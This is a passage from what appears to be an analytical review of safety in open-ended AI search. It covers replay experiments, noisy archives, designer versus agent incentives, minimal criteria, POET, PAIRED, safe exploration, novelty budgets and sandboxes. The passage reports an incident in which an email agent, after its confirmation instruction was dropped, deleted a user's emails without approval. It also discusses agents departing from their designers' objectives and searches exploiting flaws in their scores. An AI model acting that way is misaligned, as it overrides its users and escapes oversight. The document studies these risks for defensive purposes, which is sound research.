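Ecoffet and colleagues propose applying the replay experiment to open-ended search. An experimenter runs a search for a fixed time, copies its entire state, and continues each copy with a different random seed. Since the copies share a history until the fork, any differences between them must come from later chance events. They cite two preliminary studies of chance and contingency in evolutionary algorithms, by Taylor and Hallam (1998) and by Wagenaar and Adami (2004), whose methods could be adapted. Neither study covered safety, control, or recent open-ended algorithms.

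Forking several runs, rather than only one, would also show when an outcome becomes settled. Let $Y$ be a number that describes the outcome of a run, such as its final score, and let $S_t$ be the complete state of the search at step $t$. The variance of $Y$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S_t]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S_t)\big]$$

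The first part is the variation already settled at step $t$, and the second is the variation that comes from chance after that step. The average spread among copies of the same run estimates the second part, and the spread across separate runs gives the total.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of runs end with a program that deletes a user's files, and set $Y = 1$ for those runs and $Y = 0$ for the rest. The total variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The invented results below show what forking might reveal:

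| Fork at | Outcome among the copies | Variance still to come | Share already settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | Half the runs never lead to deletion, and the other half do so in 20% of copies | 0.08 | 11% |
| Step 900 | One run in eight leads to deletion in 80% of copies, and the others never do | 0.02 | 78% |

An inspector at step 500 has little chance of telling which runs will end badly, however carefully they study the archive. By step 900 most of the outcome is settled, so an inspector who knows what to look for could detect it.

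Repeating a search that uses language models is expensive. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score best on hidden tests. One run took eight days. The three completed runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites. Each started from the beginning instead of branching from a partly completed run, so they show that the number of improvements varies, but not when the runs diverged or how much of the difference was already settled at any point.

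Srikanth and colleagues ran a smaller test of whether repeated runs produce the same kind of artifact. They had four agents each try three times to improve the core of a weather-forecasting model. Two of the agents had evolved during the eight-day run, and both made the same family of changes in all three attempts, with almost identical gains. The other two were the agent that the run had started from and an agent designed by people. Each reached a comparable solution at most once, and their other results varied widely. Since all four agents worked on the same task, the repeatability of the results depended on the agent as well as the problem.

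One of the two evolved agents is a descendant of the other, so their agreement on this solution is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated agents would be, although Srikanth and colleagues write that the two reached it independently. The task also had a single fixed score to maximise. Searches without one might be less consistent, as Yedid and Bell's digital organisms suggest.

### Results that do not repeat when tested again

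Runs can also appear to differ because the measurements are noisy. A robot might start in a slightly different position each time and so reach a different speed. Flageat and Cully (2023) study this problem in quality-diversity search in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*. They use "reproducibility" to mean whether one stored solution gives similar results when it is tested again, not whether two runs of the search agree.

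MAP-Elites normally tests each candidate once. In the earlier grid of robots, it discarded a short, light robot that ran at 2.0 metres per second because the robot already in that cell had run at 2.1. If the stored robot's average speed is only 1.4 and the discarded one's is 2.0, the algorithm has kept the worse robot because of one lucky test, and will keep it until another robot in that cell scores above 2.1. Flageat and Cully write that, according to earlier studies, such lucky solutions can make up most of the final collection.

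The same can happen with behaviour. A robot's cell never changes in the grid of heights and weights, but many grids sort robots by what they do, such as where they finish. A robot that finishes somewhere different each time can enter several cells. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, warn that the archive may end up with just a few solutions that behave alike while appearing to hold many different ones.

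Flageat and Cully check an archive's contents by testing every stored solution 512 more times and building a corrected archive from each solution's median score and behaviour. Their comparison confirmed that plain MAP-Elites does poorly under uncertainty. Some methods that allow for noise did better, including one that retests the whole archive once per generation. Anyone who compares forked searches needs a similar correction, or they may mistake noise in the final tests for a real difference between the copies.

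More testing does not always lead to a solution that is both good and consistent. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a fast robot that is more likely to fall over than a slower one. Neither is better in general, so the user has to decide how much speed to give up for consistency. When they built this choice into the search, their methods generally produced better archives than earlier methods across nine tasks, although they had not designed them to do so. They also distinguish reproducibility from robustness, which means performing well in conditions that did not occur in training. For example, a robot that repeats its walk perfectly on the training floor may still slip on a smoother one.

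Safety tests have the same weakness when they run only once per candidate. An agent that misbehaves in one trial out of ten has a 90% chance of passing a single trial and a 12% chance of passing twenty in a row. In a search that tests thousands of agents, some with this fault will probably pass the twenty-trial test and enter the archive.

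## What designers control and what emerges

Repeated runs of a search can all produce the same unwanted result. Ecoffet and colleagues trace such results to mismatches between three levels. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, which usually includes doing no harm, even if the experimenter never says so. The explicit incentives are the selection pressure that the program actually applies. Agent incentives are the goals that the search's agents come to pursue, if those agents can learn for themselves.

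| Level | Image classifier | Biological evolution, treated as a search for beneficial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Label photographs correctly | Intelligent beings that do good |
| Explicit incentives | Label more of the training photographs correctly | Survive and reproduce |
| Agent incentives | None, since a classifier pursues nothing | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives |

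A mismatch between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives is a specification problem, as when a vacuum punctures its own bag. A mismatch between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives can stay hidden until conditions change. For example, hunger kept our ancestors alive when food was scarce, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

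### Designing a process instead of a product

The gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives is usually wider in open-ended search. A classifier's reward describes the product, so an engineer can compare the two and correct the reward. But a researcher who hopes that general intelligence will emerge in a simulated world might reward organisms for surviving and reproducing rather than for intelligence. The researcher is then relying on a theory that competition to survive will eventually favour intelligent organisms, and the theory may be wrong even if the program measures survival perfectly. Finding out may take most of a run.

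Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the choice of rules with two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency assigns the research and restricts what scientists may tell each other. The second society will probably make little progress, but the first may also publish better ways to build biological or nuclear weapons. The example makes a tension between creativity and control plausible but doesn't measure it. It also leaves out compromises such as free research with restricted publication, which is similar to how security researchers already handle responsible disclosure of software flaws.

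Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how much control a designer has. Researchers would write down an ideal objective exactly, then train a second program to choose the explicit incentives, rewarding it when the resulting agents do well on the ideal objective. The experiment deliberately avoids the difficulty of putting human intentions into code. If the trained program could not find incentives that work, the obstacle would probably lie in the dynamics of the search, and a better description of the goal would not remove it.

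Interactions between agents make those dynamics harder to control. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, the earlier version of their position paper, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) imagine several agents whose incentives push them into a situation where they must harm others, even though none of them aims to cause harm. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this problem.

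### Agents that outgrow the search's incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues apply the three levels to biological evolution, treating it as if its ideal objective were beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive to survive and reproduce seems to have nothing to do with that objective, yet evolution produced humans, who then partly stopped following the incentive. For instance, sexual desire encouraged reproduction until people could use birth control. Reasoning at first helped people survive, but they have since used it to ask where their desires come from and whether they are worth following.

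Ecoffet and colleagues think it was good that humans escaped the incentives of evolution, the search that made them. A society that cared only about reproducing as much as possible would have no use for love, justice or deep intellectual work. From this point of view, they write, nearly everything of moral worth came from that escape. It may therefore be desirable for the agents in an open-ended search to outgrow its incentives too.

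The standard view in AI alignment is that such a departure is dangerous. Sheth and colleagues use the same example, citing people's taste for sugary food and protected sex to show that agents can acquire goals the search never rewarded. The worry is that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would take extreme measures to achieve it. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine turns the universe into paperclips. The machine might understand that paperclips are trivial and still keep making them, because according to the orthogonality thesis an agent's ability to achieve goals does not determine which goals it has. Alignment researchers therefore try to write objectives that fully capture human interests, and they watch for agents that depart from those objectives.

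These views conflict less than they seem to, since agent incentives should match the ideal objective on either view. Almost any departure from the explicit incentives makes things worse if those incentives are close to the ideal. But if they are as far from it as reproduction is from justice, a departure may bring the agents closer or take them somewhere worse, just as human evolution led to both justice and drug addiction.

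Evolution is weak evidence that departures from a designer's objective tend to go well. Ecoffet and colleagues chose the ideal objective after they knew the result, and the people who judge that result are products of the search. A designer who wanted organisms to reproduce would count birth control as a failure. Life on Earth is also a single run, and replay experiments don't clearly show whether another run would end similarly.

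Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if moral realism is correct, and some moral claims are objectively true, a search may be more likely to produce agents that reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. They acknowledge that moral realism is contested and that the orthogonality thesis has relatively strong philosophical support. Other researchers expect cooperation to emerge from interactions between agents without anyone imposing it. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a long or weakly constrained search.

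### Tame foxes, cane toads and killer bees

People have sometimes controlled the products of evolution very successfully. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes an experiment that bred foxes for tameness alone, starting with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a commercial fur farm. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the experiment as taking only 30 generations. According to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, the tamest class grew from 2% of the foxes in the sixth generation to about 70% later.

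Interventions in wild ecosystems often go much worse. Ecoffet and colleagues give two examples. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads did enormous ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. The aggressive honeybees known as "killer bees" resulted from an attempt to increase honey production.

The fox breeders selected for the trait they wanted, could check it in every generation, and kept the animals in cages. The people who released the toads could choose only which animal to release and where. After that, the outcome depended on an ecosystem they did not understand, and they could not take the toads back.

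Breeding tame foxes is a directed search that starts from a product of evolution, which is an open-ended search. It shows that people can adapt such products afterwards, but it is weak evidence that they could have steered evolution towards foxes in the first place. An engineer can copy the breeders' conditions by isolating agents and testing each generation for a visible trait. Even then, selection changes a population without guaranteeing that every member has the trait. With 70% of the foxes in the tamest class, 30% were still outside it, which would be far too many if the trait were an agent's refusal to attack other computers.

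### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues extend the tension between creativity and control into a three-way trade-off between speed (how fast a system generates new artifacts), novelty (how original those artifacts are) and safety (whether the system respects its constraints and avoids harmful results). In the 2025 version of their paper, they say that optimising two of these often compromises the third, but in the 2026 version they say that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third".

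Neither version derives the claim. The 2026 version gives the example of OpenClaw, agent software that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Software can evidently grow faster than people secure it. But without a slower or less varied registry for comparison, the example cannot show that speed and novelty caused the vulnerabilities, let alone made them inevitable.

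Part of the claim is true by definition. If a system already has the best combination of speed, novelty and safety that any method can achieve, improving two of them must reduce the third, because otherwise a better combination would exist. A system below that limit does not have to make this trade-off. For example, the number-puzzle search on an isolated computer could become faster and more original without becoming less safe.

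The case for a trade-off is stronger when people have limited time to check artifacts. Sheth and colleagues note in the 2025 version that artifacts grow more complex over a run and take more work to evaluate. Suppose a search produces $r$ artifacts a week, each takes $c$ hours to check, and reviewers have $B$ hours. They can check everything only if

$$r\,c \le B$$

Reviewers with 40 hours a week can check 80 artifacts if each takes half an hour. If more novel artifacts take an hour each, reviewers can check only 40, and a search that still produces 80 leaves half of them unchecked. In that case, speed and novelty compete with safety. But hiring more reviewers or building a faster checker increases $B$, so the limit depends on resources.

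A filter can improve both speed and safety if the candidates it removes are useless as well as dangerous. Suppose a laboratory has time for 1,000 full tests of walking robots a day, and 30% of candidates fall over and damage themselves. If a simulation could identify every robot that would fall, in 1% of the time a full test takes, the laboratory could try about 1,408 candidates a day. About 986 of them could walk, up from 700, and none would fall in a full test. The walking robots would be as varied as before, so making the search safer does not necessarily make it slower or less varied. This example assumes that the simulation is accurate and that robots that fall, unlike slow ones in a MAP-Elites grid, never have valuable descendants.

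Lehman and Stanley tested a filter for usefulness in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). Their method rewards novelty, but only among candidates that meet a minimal criterion for reproducing. In two maze tasks, it produced solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or directed search. However, the criterion can be hard to choose, and the search may need a starting candidate that already meets it.

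Real robots have also learned varied behaviour with a safety filter in place. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025), a four-legged robot discovered its own ways of walking. The system stored skills only from states that people had defined as safe, in this case upright ones, and its training also constrained unsafe behaviour. In simulation, the stored skills covered four times as much of the range of average joint angles as those of two other methods. But one of those methods learns a single way of walking and the other learned eight, so the comparison does not show how much the filter reduced variety.

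Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, measured the cost of safety more directly. They trained a simulated agent to move around a circular room with four hazardous areas, using the reward

$$r = r_{\text{diversity}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{preference}}$$

where the second term favours travelling far while avoiding the hazards. A higher $\alpha$ generally gives safer but less diverse skills. They then had another program use the learned skills to reach random goals, without telling it where the hazards were:

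| How the agent learned its skills | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity only | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Diversity and preference together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preference first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Adding the preference cut the hazard cost by 44% and lost one percentage point of goals, about the size of the uncertainty in the figures. The method that reduced the hazard cost further lost about 30 points. Safety did trade off against goals, but the agent could become much safer before it lost many of them. The room was very simple, though, and a formula stood in for the human preferences. In another task, Hussonnois and colleagues used a preference for pushing a box as far as possible, and all five robots moved the box to a wider range of places. That result is little evidence about safety because the preference was about usefulness.

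Sheth and colleagues give practical advice that does not depend on the word "necessarily". They want designers to state openly how they balance speed, novelty and safety, and to allow more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery or robotics. They warn that without an explicit decision, research projects may favour speed or novelty over safety.

### Searches with a fixed benchmark

Many systems that researchers call open-ended have a fixed objective. Sheth and colleagues define open-ended AI as lacking one, but their examples include FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and a reinforcement-learning system that looked for faster ways to multiply matrices. All of these score candidates on a measure chosen in advance. FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. The obvious score for such a rule is the number of bins it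 uses, which measures the product just as accuracy measures a classifier.

Developers can analyse a system that optimises a fixed score much as they would any directed search. They can list what they care about that the score leaves out, look for shortcuts that raise the score, and test the highest-scoring results on data the search never used. These checks matter because searches do exploit flaws in their scores. A fixed score also gives developers some basis for forecasting what the search will produce.

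The score only partly determines what these systems produce. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets low-scoring agents become parents, so its archive can contain agents that a purely directed search would have discarded. A coding benchmark may also not measure what an agent does besides solving the problems. Still, if a fixed score determines which artifacts survive, developers should start by examining that score. Without such a score, they need to explain why they expect their rules to produce the results they want, and give their evidence.

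## Filters and constraints on generated tasks and environments

A search that generates its own tasks produces many that teach an agent nothing, because they are trivial, impossible or meaningless. Designers add filters to remove these before an agent spends much time on them. A filter could remove dangerous tasks too, but only if someone can describe the danger beforehand and detect it with reasonable effort. The best-known filters check whether an agent can learn from a task, which is easier than detecting danger.

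### Minimal criteria

The simplest filter is the minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail test that an individual must meet to reproduce. Lehman and Stanley added it to novelty search. In the maze without outer walls, a criterion such as staying inside the maze removes the robots that wander off. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* also uses the idea to describe nature, where all successful organisms survive and reproduce, and evolution keeps finding new ways of doing so.

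Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied the strictness of the test that creatures must pass to reproduce in a simulated world called Chromaria. The creatures are small coloured images, each steered by a neural network that senses nearby colours. To pass, a creature must move away from its birthplace and plant itself on ground whose colours resemble its own. Its body then becomes part of the ground, which changes where later creatures can plant themselves. Creatures do not compete, because every one that passes can reproduce.

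Each of the 50 runs started from the same creature and lasted 350,000 reproductions. Soros and colleagues changed only how closely the colours had to match, except in a control where every creature reproduced no matter what it did. To measure variety, they sorted the creatures into 216 bins by colour. They also counted how many separate groups of neighbouring bins the current parents occupied.

| Required colour match | Runs | Bins filled over a whole run | Separate colour groups at one time |
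|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.6 |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.2 |

At 95%, the world hardly changed over hundreds of thousands of reproductions. The widest range of behaviour appeared at 75%. Without a criterion, the creatures filled every colour bin but gradually stopped trying to plant, and many crashed into walls. Counting filled bins alone would not have shown the damage from removing the filter.

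Soros and colleagues also note that a criterion can be very strict even when many creatures pass it. The offspring of creatures that passed tend to resemble their parents, so a population can settle into the small region that the criterion allows. Even a 90% pass rate therefore doesn't show that a safety filter barely restricts the search, because the search may have mostly stopped producing candidates that the filter would reject. Comparing what the search discovers with and without the filter is a better test.

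Soros and colleagues take the control runs as confirmation that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from one simulated world. Planting had no effect on reproduction in the control, so selection did nothing to preserve the ability to plant. Only planted bodies alter the ground, so the visible world had to stop changing once planting was lost. A world with other sources of change might have kept changing.

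Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, applied minimal criteria to the tasks as well as the agents. They evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and of routes through them, without an archive or a measure of novelty. The method also eliminates impossible mazes without anyone defining what makes a maze impossible.

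However, the criterion for mazes is crude. A trivial maze passes as long as some network can solve it. The method also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to do so with a little training, as Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Harder mazes therefore appear only when a random change produces one that some network can already solve.

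### POET's difficulty band

POET replaces this test with a range of acceptable difficulty. It keeps a list of obstacle courses, each with its own agent, a simulated two-legged walker. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting and for effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. The list begins with a single stretch of flat ground, and at regular intervals POET adds to it as follows:

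1. Find the courses whose agents score at least 200, which usually means they can reach the end.
2. Create 512 new courses by changing the stumps, gaps, stairs or roughness of these parents.
3. Run an agent on each new course, and discard the course if the score is below 50 or above 300.
4. Admit a limited number of the rest, removing the oldest courses if the list is full. (Wang and colleagues describe the order of admission in two ways, once as favouring the most novel courses and once as favouring those with the lowest scores.)

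Between these rounds, each agent trains on its own course. POET also tests the agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's agent if another agent does better there.

An agent that scores 60 on a new course is far from solving it, but POET accepts the course because the agent may learn to solve it with training. Whether a course is too hard depends on which agent attempts it. Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new agents on each from scratch, five times per course. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These agents had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stand still, which avoided the penalty for falling. POET's filter rejects courses on which the agent scores below 50, so it would have rejected all three if it had tested them with these agents.

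Dennis and colleagues criticise POET for relying on hand-picked thresholds and for wasting computation on courses it then discards. The thresholds of 50 and 300 also make sense only for this reward, so applying POET to programming tasks would require finding new ones.

### Regret in PAIRED

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, needs no such thresholds. It rewards the maze generator for regret, the amount by which the antagonist outscores the protagonist. Since one attempt can be unlucky, both agents try each maze several times, and the generator receives

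$$\text{regret} \approx \max_{\tau^A} U(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U(\tau^P)\big]$$

where $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are attempts by the antagonist and the protagonist. The formula compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average one. A few clumsy attempts by the antagonist therefore do not make a solvable maze look impossible.

Suppose an agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less the longer it takes. With invented scores, four mazes might compare like this:

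| Maze | Antagonist's best | Protagonist's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Short detour | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Long winding route | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Goal walled in | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The generator gains most from the short detour. The protagonist fails on the long route too, but even the antagonist earns little there because it takes so long to finish. A bonus for speed therefore leads the generator to the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist averages 0.75 on the short detour, the regret there drops to 0.05 and the long route becomes the better choice, so the mazes get harder without anyone setting a schedule.

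Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if all three learners reach an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the generator and antagonist also cannot do better by changing theirs together. They also prove that such a protagonist will succeed in every solvable environment, provided that some single policy could do so and that the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. Both results describe an ideal case, because training does not always reach an equilibrium.

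PAIRED's agents solved two difficult human-designed mazes, which they had not trained on, in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a generator that minimised their reward managed 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. An experiment with a simulated hopping robot shows why minimising reward works badly. An adversary pushed on the robot's joints, and Dennis and colleagues limited the adversary's strength for the first 300 rounds of training. When they removed the limit, the reward-minimising adversary made hopping impossible and the robot's reward stayed at zero. The adversary that maximised regret kept the task feasible.

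### Constraints that most candidates fail

Some requirements are so strict that nearly every candidate fails them. For example, a randomly generated level for a strategy game may have no path between the two players' bases. A search that discards every such level may have almost none left, even though many of the discarded levels needed only one more change.

Antonios Liapis, Georgios Yannakakis and Julian Togelius developed constrained novelty search to generate novel game levels that satisfy constraints. The algorithm keeps feasible levels, which satisfy the constraints, in one population and infeasible levels in another. It selects feasible levels for novelty and infeasible levels for how close they come to satisfying the constraints. Offspring join whichever population they qualify for. A second version selects for novelty in both populations. The first version needs more than a pass-or-fail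 test because it has to measure how badly each infeasible level fails.

This works for unplayable game levels because they do no harm. It would be a bad way to enforce a safety constraint on artifacts that are dangerous to run, because the algorithm is designed to keep, test and breed those that violate the constraint.

### Learnable tasks can be harmful

None of these filters measures harm unless the designer includes a measure of it in the criterion, the constraint or the reward. Any filter based on learnability will therefore favor tasks that train a dangerous skill the agent has half learned. Suppose a system generates computer-security tasks, and in one of them the agent breaks into a simulated hospital server in half its attempts. Scoring tasks by $p(1-p)$ gives this one the highest possible score, 0.25. A difficulty band would accept it too, and so would PAIRED if a second agent broke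 in more reliably.

A regret score can favour careless behaviour. Suppose the shortest route through a maze goes through a shelf of vases. The antagonist smashes through and gets a reward of 0.9, while the protagonist walks around the shelf and gets 0.5. The regret is 0.4, so the generator is rewarded for building more mazes like it, and the protagonist can increase its reward by smashing vases too. Subtracting a full point for breaking the shelf would make walking around the antagonist's best option as well and eliminate the regret, but the designer has to anticipate the damage to include that penalty.

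Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into minimal criterion coevolution. For example, a maze might reproduce only if some network solves it without breaking anything. Soros and colleagues' experiment is a reason to check how strict such a rule is before relying on it, since an overly strict criterion can nearly stop the search.

### Finding good niches without visiting bad ones

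Filters such as POET's discard a candidate only after testing it. That is too late if the test itself can do damage, as when a robot has to fall over before anyone learns that its controller is bad. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term selective discovery for the problem of finding desirable artifacts without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. They ask how far this is possible, and what resources it takes to achieve it with a given level of confidence.

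Ecoffet and colleagues propose two benchmarks but report no results for either. In the simpler one, a search must find as many new ways of moving as it can without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. The other uses the Innovation Engine, a version of MAP-Elites that evolves images. Each niche is a category of object, and an image's score is how confidently a trained neural network assigns it to that category. The experimenter lists wanted and forbidden categories, and the search must produce high-scoring images for the wanted ones without ever producing one for a forbidden one. They suggest that the search might use relationships in meaning between the categories to avoid the forbidden ones.

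Those relationships may not help much. According to Wang and colleagues, the ancestors of a good image in the Innovation Engine often belonged to seemingly unrelated categories, and the search had to go through those categories to fill some of the later ones. Forbidding one category could therefore cut off several that the experimenter wants, and nobody could easily tell in advance which ones. Running the benchmark with and without the forbidden list would show how many categories are lost.

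The experimenter must also be able to identify every hazard the agent should avoid. Hussonnois and colleagues' agent became much safer and lost little in exchange, but the researchers had marked the four hazards themselves. Their result doesn't show how much an agent would lose by avoiding unknown hazards.

A long search needs a very reliable filter. Suppose that each candidate independently has a probability $\delta$ of being catastrophic and getting past the filter. POET generates 512 candidates at a time, so a hundred rounds produce 51,200. If $\delta$ is one in 10,000, the chance that at least one catastrophic candidate gets through is 99.4%. To keep that chance below 5%, $\delta$ must be no more than about one in a million. Showing by experiment that a filter is this reliable would take about three million trials without a failure, on candidates that resemble what the search produces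 later.

If the search never ends, no fixed error rate above zero is low enough. The error rate $\delta_t$ for candidate $t$ has to keep falling, for example according to

$$\delta_t = \frac{0.05}{t(t+1)}$$

These rates sum to 0.05 over all candidates, so the total chance of a catastrophe stays at or below 5%. By candidate 1,000, the filter may let through only one catastrophe in about 20 million. It has to become more reliable as the artifacts become less like anything its designers have seen. A filter that accepts only what it can prove safe avoids this problem if its proofs cover the relevant harm, but it will reject many harmless artifacts.

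### Safe exploration

Safe exploration methods begin with something known to be safe and work outwards. Suppose an engineer can measure a safety margin $s(x)$ for each artifact $x$, such as how many more degrees a walking robot could tilt before falling. Suppose the engineer also knows that the margin never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance between artifacts. Then for any untested artifact $x'$,

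$$s(x') \ge s(x) - L\,d(x,x')$$

where $d$ is the distance. If the robot has a margin of 12 degrees at 1.0 metre per second, and each extra 0.1 metres per second costs at most 3 degrees, it can try any speed up to 1.4 without falling. Say it tries 1.3 and still has 8 degrees left. It can now go up to about 1.56, and the range it knows to be safe has grown without a fall.

Engineers often don't know $L$, so they estimate the margin statistically. Sheth and colleagues recommend, among other techniques, confidence bounds from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value for each untested point along with an uncertainty, which usually grows with distance from the tested points. The search tests $x$ only if

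$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge 0$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted margin, $\sigma$ the uncertainty and $\beta$ a number that sets how cautious to be. With $\beta = 2$, a predicted margin of 6 degrees passes if the uncertainty is 2 degrees and fails if it is 4.

Sheth and colleagues also mention reachability analysis, which works out what states a system could reach, and shielding, which blocks an unsafe action before the agent takes it. Both need a definition of the states to avoid and a good enough model of what each action leads to.

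This caution limits discovery. Suppose the robot can walk safely up to 1.6 metres per second and run safely above 2.2, but falls at every speed in between. A search that extends the safe range a little at a time will stop at 1.6 and never reach the speeds at which the robot can run.

The more serious weakness is that someone must choose beforehand which safety margin to measure. If the robot learns to kick loose objects across the room, its tilt may stay well within limits. The Gaussian process would correctly predict a comfortable margin, and the search would go on testing harder kicks. More tilt data would not help, because the harm comes from the kicked objects, which nobody is measuring.

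For programs, even a well-chosen margin may be hard to extrapolate. On many computers, deleting "./tmp" removes a subfolder of the program's working folder, while deleting "/tmp", a change of one character, removes a folder that the whole system shares. If the search measures distance by the amount of text changed, no useful value of $L$ exists. A better measure would compare what the programs do, but that may require running them.

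### Limits on novelty and complexity

A designer can limit how much artifacts change at a time instead of predicting which ones are safe. Sheth and colleagues propose novelty or complexity budgets that limit how quickly or how much successive artifacts may change, so that people have a better chance of following them.

POET already has limits of this kind, built into how it encodes courses. A single mutation can raise the upper end of the range of gap widths by at most 0.4 units. That end starts at 0.8 and cannot exceed 10, so a lineage needs at least 23 mutations after its first gap to reach the widest gaps. The tallest stumps also take at least 23 mutations to reach from the first stump. Someone who inspected every generation would see the gaps widening long before they reached the maximum.

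A limit on each step does not limit the total, however. If no artifact may be further than $\epsilon$ from its parent, then after $n$ generations the only guarantee is

$$d(x_0, x_n) \le n\epsilon$$

and the right-hand side grows forever. POET's courses stay within bounds because Wang and colleagues also set a maximum for each kind of obstacle.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping the search within a distance $\epsilon$ of behaviour already known to be safe. If the set of safe behaviours is fixed, this limits how far the search can drift in total. But a bounded region described by a fixed number of measurements can hold only finitely many artifacts that differ from one another by some minimum amount, so a search that requires such a difference must eventually run out of new artifacts. If the designer instead adds each approved artifact to the safe set, the search can continue, but it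 can again drift any distance in small steps. A designer who wants both safety and endless novelty then has to rely on the approvals being right.

These budgets also depend on small changes having small effects. Even in POET, Wang and colleagues found that very small differences in surface roughness sometimes greatly affected the walkers, and they gave roughness its own mutation rule. In a program, a one-character edit can be harmful and still fit within any budget. Complexity is also a poor guide to harm, since a three-line program can erase a disk. A budget probably helps mainly by giving reviewers less to read at each step, and that helps only if someone reviews the changes.

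### Fixed rules and sandboxes

Some acts are bad enough that a designer can forbid them outright, whatever the search produces. Sheth and colleagues suggest writing the rules as general principles, which a language model can apply to new situations, but they accept that no list of rules will cover every unsafe behaviour. The designer must know which acts to forbid, because the rules can miss a harmful act they don't mention. A model that interprets the rules loosely might catch it, but the filter would then depend on the model's judgement instead of a fixed rule.

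A rule can also fail to prevent an act that it clearly covers. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported incident in which a user told an OpenClaw agent working on their email inbox to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the earlier conversation and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The instruction was meant to prevent exactly this kind of mistake, but it was stored only in text that the software could discard. If the mail server had refused to delete anything without the user's approval, it would have blocked the deletions even after the agent lost the instruction.

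A sandbox extends this approach from one action to everything outside the search. It is an isolated environment, such as a computer without a network connection, in which artifacts can run without affecting anything else. Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes and limits on real-world actions to reduce risk while oversight methods improve. The designer needs to predict only the routes by which the search could affect the outside world, not what it will produce. This makes a sandbox better suited to unforeseen artifacts than a filter that has to recognise each danger. It still fails if the designer overlooks a route, such as a shared folder that another computer reads.

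A sandbox also cannot protect people from what they deliberately take out of it. If a search designs molecules, researchers will want to make some of them, and the sandbox does not make a toxic one any less dangerous in the laboratory. When a search is meant to produce useful results, someone eventually has to decide which results people may take out of the sandbox.

That decision usually rests on tests inside the sandbox, which may be misleading if conditions outside differ. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to come from agents that work in simulation and then fail in the real world. Real robots and obstacle courses are expensive to build, so they suggest a cheaper experiment with two simulators. Researchers would train walkers with POET, then test them in a second simulator that stands in for reality, either a copy of the first with different physical constants or a more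 realistic physics engine. A walker that fell over there would show that success in POET's own simulator was not enough. One that passed could still fail on real ground, because the second simulator would also leave out some features of the real world.

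## Steering the search with human choices

Filters and fixed limits work only against dangers that someone has described in advance. A person who looks at the artifacts as they appear can also reject something that nobody thought to forbid. In interactive evolution, the program shows a set of variants, the user picks the ones to keep, and the program breeds the next set from them. The idea goes back to Biomorphs, a program from Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Interactive evolution suits problems for which nobody can define a score, such as finding attractive pictures.

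### Picbreeder

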